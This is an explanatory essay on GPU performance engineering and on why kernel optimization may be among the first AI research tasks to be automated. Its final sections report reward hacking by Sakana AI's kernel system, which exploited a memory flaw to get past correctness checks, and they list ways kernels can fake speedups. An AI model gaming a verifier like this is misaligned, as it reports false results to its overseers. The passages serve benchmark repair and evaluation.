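# Performance engineering as an early target for automating AI research

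## What performance engineering is and where it sits in AI research

Performance engineering means making a fixed computation run faster or more cheaply on given hardware, without changing its result beyond an agreed tolerance. In AI, the computation is usually training a model or running a trained model to produce answers (inference), and the hardware is usually a set of graphics processing units (GPUs). The work ranges from rewriting a single operation to reorganizing a training run across thousands of chips. Engineers report the outcome as a speedup, which is the running time of the starting code (the baseline) divided by that of the new code.

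Faster code lets a developer run more experiments, or train a larger model, on the same chips. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, describes writing fast GPU code as a concrete bottleneck in AI development and says that automating it could speed up that development significantly. METR roughly estimates that well-optimized GPU code saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide.

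### GPUs, memory and kernels

A GPU applies the same simple operation to many numbers at once. This suits neural networks, whose computation is mostly multiplying large matrices. The A100, NVIDIA's 2020 data-center chip, has 108 small processors, each with 192 kilobytes of very fast on-chip memory. The model and its data are stored separately in high-bandwidth memory, which is much larger, at 40 to 80 gigabytes. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the speed of the high-bandwidth memory as 1.5 to 2.0 terabytes per second and that of the on-chip memory as about 19 terabytes per second.

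A GPU must move each number from its main memory to a processor before doing arithmetic on it, then move the result back. Moving the data often takes longer than the arithmetic. Horace He (2022), in *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles*, worked out the ratio for an A100. In one second the chip can load about 400 billion 32-bit numbers and perform nearly 20 trillion ordinary operations, or roughly 50 operations per number loaded. Since the result also has to go back, a program must do about a hundred operations on each number before arithmetic becomes the slower part. He also timed a program that repeatedly doubled every number in a table, with each doubling counting as one operation. The running time hardly changed until the program did 64 doublings per number.

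Engineers call such operations memory-bound. Large matrix multiplications are compute-bound, because they use each number in many multiplications once it is loaded, and the A100 has special circuits that perform 312 trillion of these operations per second. In BERT, an early language model, everything other than matrix multiplication made up 0.2 percent of the arithmetic. It took a far larger share of the running time, because the normalization steps ran at 1/250 of the arithmetic rate of the matrix multiplications, and the simplest number-by-number steps at 1/700.

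A kernel is a small program that carries out one or more operations on a GPU or similar chip. It loads its inputs from off-chip memory, computes, and writes its outputs back. PyTorch, the Python library in which many researchers write neural networks, normally runs operations one at a time, so each operation needs its own round trip to memory. Kernel fusion merges consecutive operations into one kernel, which keeps the intermediate values on the chip.

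### Fusion in numbers

Suppose a model processes a table of 62,500 rows with 4,000 numbers in each, or 250 million numbers in total. At 4 bytes per number, the table fills 1 gigabyte. The model first applies an elementwise operation, which replaces each number with a function of itself, and then a normalization, which shifts and scales each row to have mean zero and variance one. Moving 1 gigabyte takes 0.67 milliseconds at a bandwidth of 1.5 terabytes per second.

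| | Read | Written | Time for the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementwise kernel | 1 GB | 1 GB | 1.33 ms |
| Normalization kernel | 1 GB | 1 GB | 1.33 ms |
| Both kernels, one after the other | 2 GB | 2 GB | 2.67 ms |
| One fused kernel | 1 GB | 1 GB | 1.33 ms |

If the two steps together need ten operations per number, they take 2.5 billion operations in total, which the A100 completes in about 0.13 milliseconds. Fusion doesn't reduce this arithmetic, but it gives a 2x speedup by removing one write and one read of the whole table. The fused kernel needs to read the table only once because each 16-kilobyte row fits in on-chip memory while the kernel computes the row's mean and variance. Real kernels run somewhat below peak bandwidth, but the proportions stay the same.

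### The tools

An engineer can write the fused kernel by hand in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs in a dialect of C++. The programmer must group memory accesses into large transactions, place data in on-chip memory, and divide the work within and among the GPU's small processors. Triton is a Python-like language whose compiler handles all of this except dividing work among processors. OpenAI, which develops Triton, reported that a matrix multiplication written in about 25 lines of Triton reached peak performance.

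With torch.compile, a feature of PyTorch, the researcher writes no kernels. *Optimus* (2026), a paper on transforming PyTorch models, explains that the compiler records a model's operations as a graph, sorts them into groups that it can fuse, and generates Triton kernels for the GPU. Wen, Wang and Jiao (2026), in *Deep Learning Compilers*, measured the speedup on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. A chain of elementwise operations ran 8.21x faster than in ordinary PyTorch. A normalization followed by several elementwise steps, which is similar to the worked example but has more intermediate tables to eliminate, ran 4.43x faster. An attention block did not speed up, because most of its time went into library kernels that experts had already optimized. Compilation also takes time, and the normalization graph had to run 1,458 times before the time saved made up for the 0.7 seconds of the first call.

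Ordinary PyTorch is a slow baseline for memory-bound work, so when an automatically written kernel runs much faster than it, part of the speedup may be available to anyone who turns on PyTorch's compiler.

Engineers find out what limits a program with a profiler, a tool that records where the time goes. PyTorch's own profiler draws a timeline that shows gaps in the GPU's activity, while NVIDIA's Nsight Compute examines memory use and bottlenecks inside a single kernel. Sometimes the limit is neither arithmetic nor memory but what Horace He calls overhead, the time Python and PyTorch take to determine what to run next. He calculated that an A100 could perform 9.75 million operations in the time Python takes for one addition. The right fix depends on the cause, because more arithmetic power does nothing for a memory-bound program, and moving less data does little for one that spends its time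 in the Python interpreter.

### FlashAttention, an expert kernel with an idea in it

The worked example was easy to fuse because a whole row fitted on the chip. Attention, which a language model uses to relate every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text to every other, was harder. For a text of N tokens, the model multiplies two matrices to get an N × N table of scores. A step called softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to one, and the model uses these weights to average the rows of a third matrix. Softmax subtracts the row's largest score from every score so the exponentials don't overflow, takes the exponential of each result, and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The largest score and the sum both depend on the entire row, so standard implementations wrote the full table to the large store and read it back.

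The kernel that Dao and colleagues wrote works through each row in blocks and keeps two running figures: m, the largest score so far, and ℓ, the sum of the exponentials relative to m. To merge two blocks it computes

m = max(m₁, m₂)

ℓ = e^(m₁−m) ℓ₁ + e^(m₂−m) ℓ₂

and rescales the partial output to match. Suppose that one block holds the scores 1 and 3, and the next 5 and 2. The first gives m₁ = 3 and ℓ₁ = 1.135, the second m₂ = 5 and ℓ₂ = 1.050, and the merged sum is 0.135 × 1.135 + 1.050 = 1.203, exactly what a pass over all four scores would give. The N × N table never reaches the large store. Training needs the table a second time, when the model computes its corrections, and the kernel simply recalculates it.

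For the attention in GPT-2 medium, a 2019 language model, Dao and colleagues counted 75.2 billion operations with their method, FlashAttention, against 66.6 billion with the standard one. But memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. FlashAttention computes softmax with a running sum, which *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018) had already used to cut memory accesses from four per number to three. Dao and colleagues saw that the running sum also allowed all of attention to become one kernel. A compiler that merges neighboring operations without rewriting them would not have found this kernel, because it depends on an algebraic property of softmax.

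The gain on a whole training run was smaller and depended on the code used for comparison. GPT-2 small trained 3.5x faster than with the widely used Hugging Face code, but about 1.7x faster than with Megatron-LM, which was better optimized. BERT trained 15 percent faster than with the code NVIDIA had used to set a speed record for training it.

Such kernels also lose their lead when the hardware changes. The survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes kernel optimization as inherently non-scalable, because a kernel that fits one chip and workload often cannot be reused on another. FlashAttention is now in its fourth version. On Blackwell, a recent generation of NVIDIA GPUs, matrix multiplication is so fast that normalization can be the bottleneck in attention. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent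 Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average gain of 7.3 percent over FlashAttention-4, partly from replacing the running maximum with a fixed value, which removes the repeated rescaling that made the 2022 kernel possible.

### From kernels to whole training runs

Fusion can combine far more than two operations. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025) describes a single kernel that performs the entire forward pass of a small language model, from input to output. The kernel used 78 percent of the memory bandwidth of an H100, the A100's successor, and ran more than 1.5x faster than existing systems.

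Large models are also split across many chips, which must exchange partial results, and much of performance engineering involves overlapping that communication with other computation. Scheduling determines which chip does what and when, and, in inference, which users' requests to process together. Data loading has to deliver training examples fast enough to keep the GPUs busy. Tests on a single GPU are the easiest to run, but they leave out communication between chips, as METR notes about its own tests.

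Engineers can also speed up a kernel by lowering its numerical precision. With 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, the fused kernel in the worked example would move half the bytes and take 0.67 milliseconds. Some chips support 8-bit numbers, though *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, notes that the 8-bit gains of FlashAttention-3 are unavailable on chips of the A100's generation or older. Lower precision introduces rounding errors, so the agreed tolerance starts to matter. Engineers judge a kernel by the quality of the whole model and the stability of its training, as well as by its output on test inputs.

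Some changes made to speed up a whole training script are research rather than performance engineering. Speeding up data loading is performance engineering because it leaves the result unchanged. Replacing exact attention with a faster approximation, or changing the rule by which the model learns, is research because it alters what the script computes, and engineers have to train a model to find out whether the trade was a good one.

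### The parts of AI research and development

AI research and development (AI R&D) is all the work of producing better models. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, draws on interviews with eight researchers and engineers about how they spend their days and which tasks AI might take over. The table below regroups the study's categories into six parts. Its last column summarizes the findings as of August 2024, before the current generation of AI agents.

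| Part | Typical work | Mostly code or mostly judgment | Ease of automation, as seen in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance engineering | Making working code faster or cheaper | Code | Unclear |
| Other engineering | Writing first versions of experiments, debugging | Code | Easier |
| Running specified experiments | Allocating chips, launching jobs, watching for failures | Code and operations | Easier for monitoring, unclear for the rest |
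| Designing experiments | Turning an idea into a test, setting priorities | Judgment | Unclear |
| Choosing directions | Deciding which problems deserve the effort | Judgment | Harder |
| Interpreting results | Deciding what a result means and what caused it | Judgment | Harder |

Owen defined performance engineering more broadly to include improving datasets, which changes the trained model and so falls outside the narrower definition. Researchers often call the judgment in the lower rows "taste", meaning knowing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust.

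The time spent on each kind of research work is a poor guide to its importance. All eight interviewees said engineering and debugging were time-consuming. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses matter enormously to a project, although these seemed to take little dedicated time. For performance engineering alone, METR guesses that a leading developer spends about five engineer-years optimizing inference for each new model architecture.

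The parts of AI research also depend on one another. *KernelBench*, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, opens with a hypothetical researcher whose promising form of attention runs five times slower than standard attention until someone spends weeks working on its kernels. Without that work, a good architecture can lose to an older one just because the older one has better code. One of Owen's interviewees also doubted that research would gain much from handing over implementation, because researchers come to understand an experiment partly by writing the code themselves.

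Owen's interviewees did not place performance engineering among the easy targets, and some named open-ended performance improvement as particularly difficult. But the case for expecting its automation early is that a machine can run, time and check each attempt within minutes. Is that enough to put performance engineering ahead of other AI research work? And if AI systems do master it, can we infer anything about the work in the lower half of the table, where timing a run can't settle who was right?

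## What makes a task easy to automate

A kernel that a machine can run, time and check within minutes has four properties that make the work easier to automate. Other research work may have only some of them, so they are worth considering separately.

Feedback time is the time from making a change to learning whether it helped. A numerical measure of success gives every attempt a score, so even small improvements show up in the score. A verifier is a procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt without human judgment, and some verifiers can run thousands of times with little compute. Fidelity is how well a test that uses little compute predicts a change's value in real use, such as full-scale training.

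Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, is fast and cheap to run, but it only accepts or rejects, so an almost finished proof gets the same result as a meaningless one. A full-scale training run produces a numerical score and has perfect fidelity because it is not a proxy, but it can take months and cost millions of dollars. A multiple-choice test scores a model cheaply and within minutes, but can be a poor guide to how useful the model is.

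### Why the properties help training and search

AI developers can use feedback in two ways. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts many tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In search, the model stays the same. A program prompts it for changes to one piece of code, keeps those that score better, and prompts it for further changes to the result.

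A task is easier to automate when feedback is fast, because more rounds of attempts fit in the same time. Renting more chips can't fully make up for slow feedback, because extra chips only let more attempts run in parallel. A series of fifty improvements, each building on the last, takes at least fifty times as long as one round of feedback.

A numeric score helps most when progress comes in small steps. If a verifier only returns pass or fail, and every attempt at a task fails, the model learns nothing from that task. Running times can still rank kernels when all of them pass. They also let a search keep a 1 percent gain, and thirty such gains compound to make a program about 35 percent faster.

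A fast, automatic verifier matters because people can review only a limited number of attempts. An expert who needs ten minutes to review a kernel gets through about fifty in a working day, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can use scores for many thousands of attempts.

Fidelity determines how much all these trials are worth. A search keeps the candidate with the highest test score, which may be the best one or just the one that the test flatters most. Suppose that true values and test scores both follow a bell curve, with correlation r between them. The candidate with the best score out of N then has an expected true value of

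r × m(N)

standard deviations above the average, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. For 1,000 candidates m is 3.24, so a perfect test finds a candidate 3.24 standard deviations above average, and a test with r = 0.5 finds one only 1.62 above. A perfect test would need just 12 candidates to do as well as that. Repeating a noisy test raises r, but repetition doesn't help when the test measures the wrong thing.

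### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei generalized these advantages into a prediction. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He lists five things that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be scored by degree. The first is a precondition for having a verifier, and the other four correspond roughly to feedback time, a verifier that takes few resources to run, fidelity and a numerical measure.

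Many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a while to solve but a moment to verify, and anyone can see whether a website works, even if it took engineers years to build. But seeing that something works is a weaker check than it looks. A verifier has to hold up against every program a search might produce, because the search needs only one that exploits a flaw to get through. Wei also gives examples where checking is harder than proposing. Anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Many scientific hypotheses are also easier to propose than to test.

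Wei argues that advance preparation can make a task easier to check than to solve. An answer key makes competition problems trivial to mark, and good test cases do the same for coding problems. This works when somebody can write the key. Nobody has an answer key for how a new architecture will perform at a hundred times the tested scale until somebody trains it at that scale, so preparing the key takes as much work as the task itself.

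He then argues that people can optimize virtually anything they can measure, and that a way to verify solutions amounts to an environment for reinforcement learning. But a measure may rise without bringing the goal any closer, and for some goals people don't share a measure. On the second problem, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate on tasks where people disagree about which outputs are acceptable. A verifier can accept several right answers, but it can't always be correct when the right answer depends on who is asking and the input doesn't indicate who that is.

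As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them. He also notes that a benchmark without the first four of his properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because there are few benchmarks of hard-to-verify tasks to compare with.

The conclusion depends heavily on the word "solvable", because being able to check an answer doesn't provide a way to find one. One multiplication can check the factors of a 2,048-bit number, but such numbers are still hard to factor. Factoring also has no partly right answers to build on, whereas a mediocre kernel can become a good one in many small steps. The graded score therefore probably helps automate kernel optimization as much as the quick check does.

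Wei's best example of the law is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs by what he calls guess-and-check. Such a system can overfit to its one problem without harm, because people only want the solution to that problem. This holds only if the scored problem is the one people care about, which is again a matter of fidelity.

### How many trials fit in a day

The price of a trial depends on chip rent. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news article on GPU rents, cites data from the firm Silicon Data that put an H100 at close to $3 an hour in August 2026, up from just under $2 in January. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives a higher figure of $4.50 an hour for on-demand rental from the cloud company Nebius, starting October 1. The table uses both prices. The chip counts in the last column are assumptions about a typical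 trial of each length.

| Length of one trial | Trials per day, one after another | Cost on one H100 | Cost on a more typical number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8,640 | About 1 cent | About 1 cent (1 chip) |
| 5 minutes | 288 | $0.25 to $0.38 | $2 to $3 (8 chips) |
| 1 day | 1 | $72 to $108 | $4,600 to $6,900 (64 chips) |
| 1 month | 0.03 | $2,160 to $3,240 | $2.2 to $3.2 million (1,000 chips) |

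A thousand chips can therefore spend a month on one large experiment or on about 259 million ten-second tests. In practice nobody gets that many useful kernel trials, because the model has to write each kernel first. Once a test takes ten seconds, writing the code is probably slower and more expensive than timing it, so an even faster test would help little. When each trial takes five minutes, the test is what limits the number of trials. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's setup for letting an agent improve a small training script, tried about 700 changes in about two days, which is roughly the rate in the table.

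Expensive trials are also becoming more expensive. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much computation went into the experiments behind 36 algorithmic innovations. Nine needed a negligible amount. Among the rest, the amount grew 2.53x a year, while the computation a dollar buys grew only about 1.3x a year, so the cost of the experiments behind such an innovation nearly doubled each year.

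A better researcher, whether human or AI, might need fewer trials, but how far skill can replace experiments is an open question in economic models of AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if more capable models and more computation for experiments are strong complements, meaning that each is worth little without the other, a shortage of computation will hold research back however capable the models become.

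### Six kinds of research work

The four properties divide AI research quite sharply. The ratings in this table are rough judgments, and the evidence for them follows.

| Work | Feedback time | Numerical measure | Cheap verifier | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fused kernel | Seconds | Running time | Yes, if well built | High on the target chip |
| A faster small training run | Minutes | Time to a set quality | Yes | Uncertain at larger scale |
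| A new optimizer | Hours to days | Training saved | Only with careful tuning | Disputed |
| A data mixture | Minutes to days | Depends on the tests chosen | For small models | Fair to high, lower for math and code |
| An architecture for large scale | Weeks or more | Partial | No | Low |
| The choice of a research question | Months to years | None agreed | No | No cheap test to rate |

A kernel's measured speedup mostly carries over to real use if the kernel is timed on the target chip with inputs of realistic size. The speedup of a whole training run is smaller than that of the kernel itself, as with FlashAttention, but an engineer can work out the difference from a profile without training anything. The main weakness is verification, since a kernel can pass a test on a few inputs and still be wrong on others.

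A small training run is almost as convenient. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. (Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and loss measures how badly it predicts text.) METR counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. METR cautions that training a model this small is probably very different from what matters above 100 billion parameters. Some of the gains still carry over. Muon, an optimizer from the contest, was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But luck can also produce apparent gains in small runs. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the changes that the autoresearch agent kept included new random seeds, which alter only the chance element in training.

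### When a new optimizer stops helping

An optimizer is the rule by which training adjusts a model's parameters. The standard one is AdamW, and inventors of rival optimizers have often claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers after tuning each one carefully. The best gave a 1.4x speedup over AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1x at 1.2 billion. Part of the speedup claimed earlier came from comparing against a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe for a small model, changing only AdamW's learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, doubled the speed of training. Stopping a comparison early could also mislead, because two optimizers could swap ranks before the end of training.

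Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, which works out how settings such as the learning rate should change as a model grows. With those rules, Muon and two similar optimizers kept a speedup of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the settings were scaled incorrectly. The paper also shows that a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in computation. If loss falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05, a 2 percent difference in loss corresponds to a 40 percent difference in computation (2 divided by 0.05). A slightly mistuned baseline can therefore produce a large apparent speedup.

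So the shrinking speedup that Wen and colleagues saw may come from the settings rather than the optimizers. Neither study went above 1.4 billion parameters. Muon has been used in much larger models, which shows that it works at that scale but not how much time it saves. An agent that tests optimizers on small models would need the right scaling rules for its results to be a useful guide to larger ones.

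### Choosing data with small models

A data mixture sets how much web text, code and other material a model trains on. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), a paper on why mixture experiments fail to scale, describes trial and error as costly and lists several methods for predicting good mixtures from smaller experiments. In *RegMix* (2024), results from models with 1 million parameters predicted how models a thousand times larger would do on new mixtures, with a correlation of 97 percent. For a fixed budget, 512 very short runs worked better than 128 longer ones, and running many short experiments suits automation.

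Other tests gave weaker results. *DataDecide* (2025) compares 25 bodies of training text and finds that rankings at 150 million parameters correctly predict the better of two at 1 billion about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports rank correlations below 0.75 with standard learning rates, and higher correlations with much smaller ones. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) notes that tiny models tend to mislead when the aim is to improve math and code, because they haven't trained enough to show a difference. The measure is also a problem, because a model's loss depends on the text used to test it, so somebody has to decide which abilities count.

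### An architecture that looked fine when small

Architectures meant for large scale are harder still. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, tried replacing part of the attention in its models with a kind whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Haohai Sun writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that small versions of these hybrid models matched full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but larger ones were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team then devised new small-scale measures of that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. Sun doubted that the new measures would hold at a still larger scale, and MiniMax went back to full attention for M2.

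Sun adds that as tasks get harder, the computation needed for a statistically reliable signal grows enormously. LMSYS (2025), a group that develops software for running language models, points out that no new measure can cover every possible weakness. The verdict on more efficient attention also wasn't final, since MiniMax planned a different form of it for its next model, according to VentureBeat's *minimax teases upcoming m3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. A search scored on the early benchmarks would have accepted the hybrid, while one scored on M2's results might have given up on efficient attention altogether.

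### Gains that depend on scale

MiniMax's hybrid looked better at small scale than it was, but the opposite error, underrating an algorithm because of small-scale results, may have mattered more in the history of AI. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They define the gain from a new algorithm as f(C), where C is the computation the old algorithm uses and C/f(C) is the computation the new one needs to reach the same performance.

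They first removed modern components from a small transformer, the attention-based architecture behind today's language models, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most components individually reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. All the tested changes since the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

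Next they trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352x efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to early transformers. A better rule for dividing computation between larger models and more data contributes another 3.7x, and changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale contribute 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x. Measured by logarithms, the two scale-dependent changes (the switch to transformers and the better rule) account for 88 percent of the total.

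A gain can grow like this when loss falls faster with computation under the new algorithm than under the old one. Suppose, using invented exponents, that the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−0.07) with the old algorithm and as C^(−0.10) with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives f(C) proportional to C^(1 − 0.07/0.10), or C^0.3, so every thousandfold increase in computation multiplies the gain by about 8. A change worth 1.2x in a small test would be worth 9.5x at a thousand times the scale. A change that made the small model slightly worse, at 0.8x, would be worth 6.4x at the larger scale, but a search that kept only improvements would already have discarded it. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that gains grow with scale.

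Their figures need caution. The fits begin at 10^16 operations, and the 2023 budget is about a million times larger, so a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the total greatly. Large LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent years learning to tune them. The experiments leave out improvements in data. Most of the individual changes they tested seemed to help equally at every scale they tried, so small tests would have predicted the benefit of those changes at larger scales. On this evidence, small tests are good at finding modest gains but don't reliably show the size of the few large ones.

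Performance engineering largely avoids the problem because engineers can measure reductions in running time directly on the chip. Gundlach and colleagues leave FlashAttention out of their tally because it cuts running time without cutting the number of operations.

### People supply the ideas

Practitioners often make a more modest claim than Wei's. In *Autoresearch for Kernels*, a July 2026 conference talk, Tejas Bhakta called GPUs "super verifiable" because an agent only has to check correctness and speed. He finds that agents are good at choosing block sizes and tuning parameters but bad at coming up with new ideas. In one of his examples, the code for selecting relevant passages from a long text processed four chunks and merged them all at the end. A person looking at the profile could see that this was wasteful and tell the agent to discard the rejected passages after each chunk, and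 the agent then worked out the details.

This is one engineer's experience, but if it is typical, it is evidence against the strong form of verifier's law, because kernels have all four properties and he still had to supply the idea. Owen's interviewees gave ease of verification as a reason to expect debugging to be automated, but their doubts about performance engineering were partly about whether AI could reason well enough.

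Optimists reply that researchers can make other work more verifiable too. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that the automatic checking now common for proofs and code will spread to all other knowledge work, with language models certifying that a document is accurate, consistent or novel. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, suggests that agents can build their own checks for parts of a problem while they work on it. AI research already has examples. The scaling rules of Qiu and colleagues made small optimizer tests more faithful, and a lower learning rate did the same for data experiments. *DataDecide* found that scoring models by the probability they give to the right answer, instead of marking their answers right or wrong, made several benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable with 0.01 percent of the computation.

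These examples make the reply credible, but researchers had to train the larger models to know that the smaller tests worked. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* required more than 20,000 training runs, including runs of large models. The evidence also covers only the scales and data that they tried, and Sun warns that a test on last month's data mixture might give the opposite result today. Researchers choosing a research question have no larger run to check their choice against. They can ask a language model whether a question looks promising, but to find out how good its answers are, they would have to follow the projects for years, including some that the model advised against.

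## How far a kernel's speed and correctness can be checked

To check a new kernel, a test program runs both the kernel and the PyTorch code it would replace, compares their outputs and times them. How much this establishes depends on which inputs the program tries, how closely the outputs must agree, and how fast the PyTorch code is.

### What a test can establish

A typical test generates random inputs of a fixed size and feeds them to both programs. The outputs rarely agree to the last digit, because a GPU rounds its results and a fast kernel often adds numbers in a different order. The test therefore accepts an output y′ if

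|y′ − y| ≤ a + r × |y|

where y is PyTorch's output, a is an absolute tolerance and r is a relative one.

Suppose the tolerances a and r are both 0.01 and the true outputs are 0.004, −0.007 and 0.009. A kernel that returns three zeros without computing anything is off by at most 0.009, so it passes. The same happens in any task whose true outputs all lie within 0.01 of zero. A tolerance of 0.0001 would reject this kernel, but also some correct ones. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that rounding alone can make a correct kernel differ from PyTorch by about 0.0001 when it sums a million numbers, and by up to 0.0006 after several such steps.

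Speed is easier to check than correctness. KernelBench runs each program three times to warm up the GPU and then averages 100 timed runs. Individual timings had a standard deviation below 3 percent of the mean, so the average has a standard error of at most about 0.3 percent if the runs vary independently.

No general procedure can decide whether two programs always give the same output. Programmers can prove individual kernels correct, and language models have begun to help write such proofs, but most benchmarks just test kernels on random inputs. The Scaling Intelligence Lab supported its choice of five inputs per task with an experiment on 100 generated kernels. All 50 that passed on five inputs also passed on 100. Nineteen computed wrong values and failed every time, and the rest crashed, didn't compile or returned outputs of the wrong shape. But all the inputs came from the same distribution,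 so the experiment couldn't detect kernels that fail only on other kinds of input.

### The first KernelBench results

KernelBench gives a language model some PyTorch code and asks for a faster replacement. Level 1 has 100 tasks with a single operation each, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 chains of operations that a kernel could fuse, and Level 3 has 50 whole networks. The main metric is

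fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) / (all tasks)

If a model writes correct kernels with speedups of 0.8x, 1.3x and 2.5x for three tasks and a wrong kernel for a fourth, its fast_0 is 75 percent, its fast_1 is 50 percent and its fast_2 is 25 percent.

DeepSeek-R1 was the best model in the February 2025 results. With one attempt per task, it beat ordinary PyTorch on 12, 36 and 2 percent of the tasks at the three levels, or just under 20 percent overall. Most failures were ordinary errors, such as code that didn't compile or gave wrong values. When R1 could revise its code over ten rounds, using error messages and a profile, the figures rose to 43, 72 and 18 percent.

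Some of these comparisons were poor measures of kernel speed, because many tasks took only microseconds and most of that time went to starting the kernel. PyTorch's compiler adds its own fixed overhead, which made compiled code easier to beat on small inputs. R1's kernels were faster than compiled code on 38 percent of the single operations, but faster than ordinary PyTorch on only 12 percent.

### Sakana AI's hundredfold speedups

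On February 20, 2025, the Tokyo startup Sakana AI published a system that translates PyTorch code into CUDA kernels, then repeatedly edits them and builds on the fastest. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. The median speedup was 1.52x on those tasks and 1.34x on all 250, but a few operations ran at least 50 times faster. In its publicity, Sakana emphasized the large speedups and claimed 10x to 100x on common operations.

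Sakana had also released more than 17,000 of the kernels. A Twitter user examined some of them, and the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. By February 24 Sakana had acknowledged this and apologized. Its statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), says the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Before publication, Sakana's staff had caught an earlier trick, in which kernels reused the results of a previous PyTorch run, and discarded the results from those kernels, but they missed the memory exploit.

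Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, then put the gain at "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. This range, 1.1x to 2x, includes the original medians, so the false results may have been mostly the largest speedups, though Ha's figure was preliminary. Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50x to 120x, and introduces a stricter benchmark.

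### Repairs to KernelBench

Such cases are examples of reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the verifier instead of doing the task. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, lists the common forms. A model may call PyTorch's existing operations instead of writing a kernel, or write a kernel and never call it. A kernel may do nothing and return memory that still holds PyTorch's correct answer. Or it may run in one GPU queue while the timer measures another.

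The lab recommends comparing every result with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An H100 can perform 990 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds, and moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds, it has skipped work or the timing is wrong. This check catches implausibly fast results, but a kernel that skips a tenth of the work can easily stay above the limit and pass.

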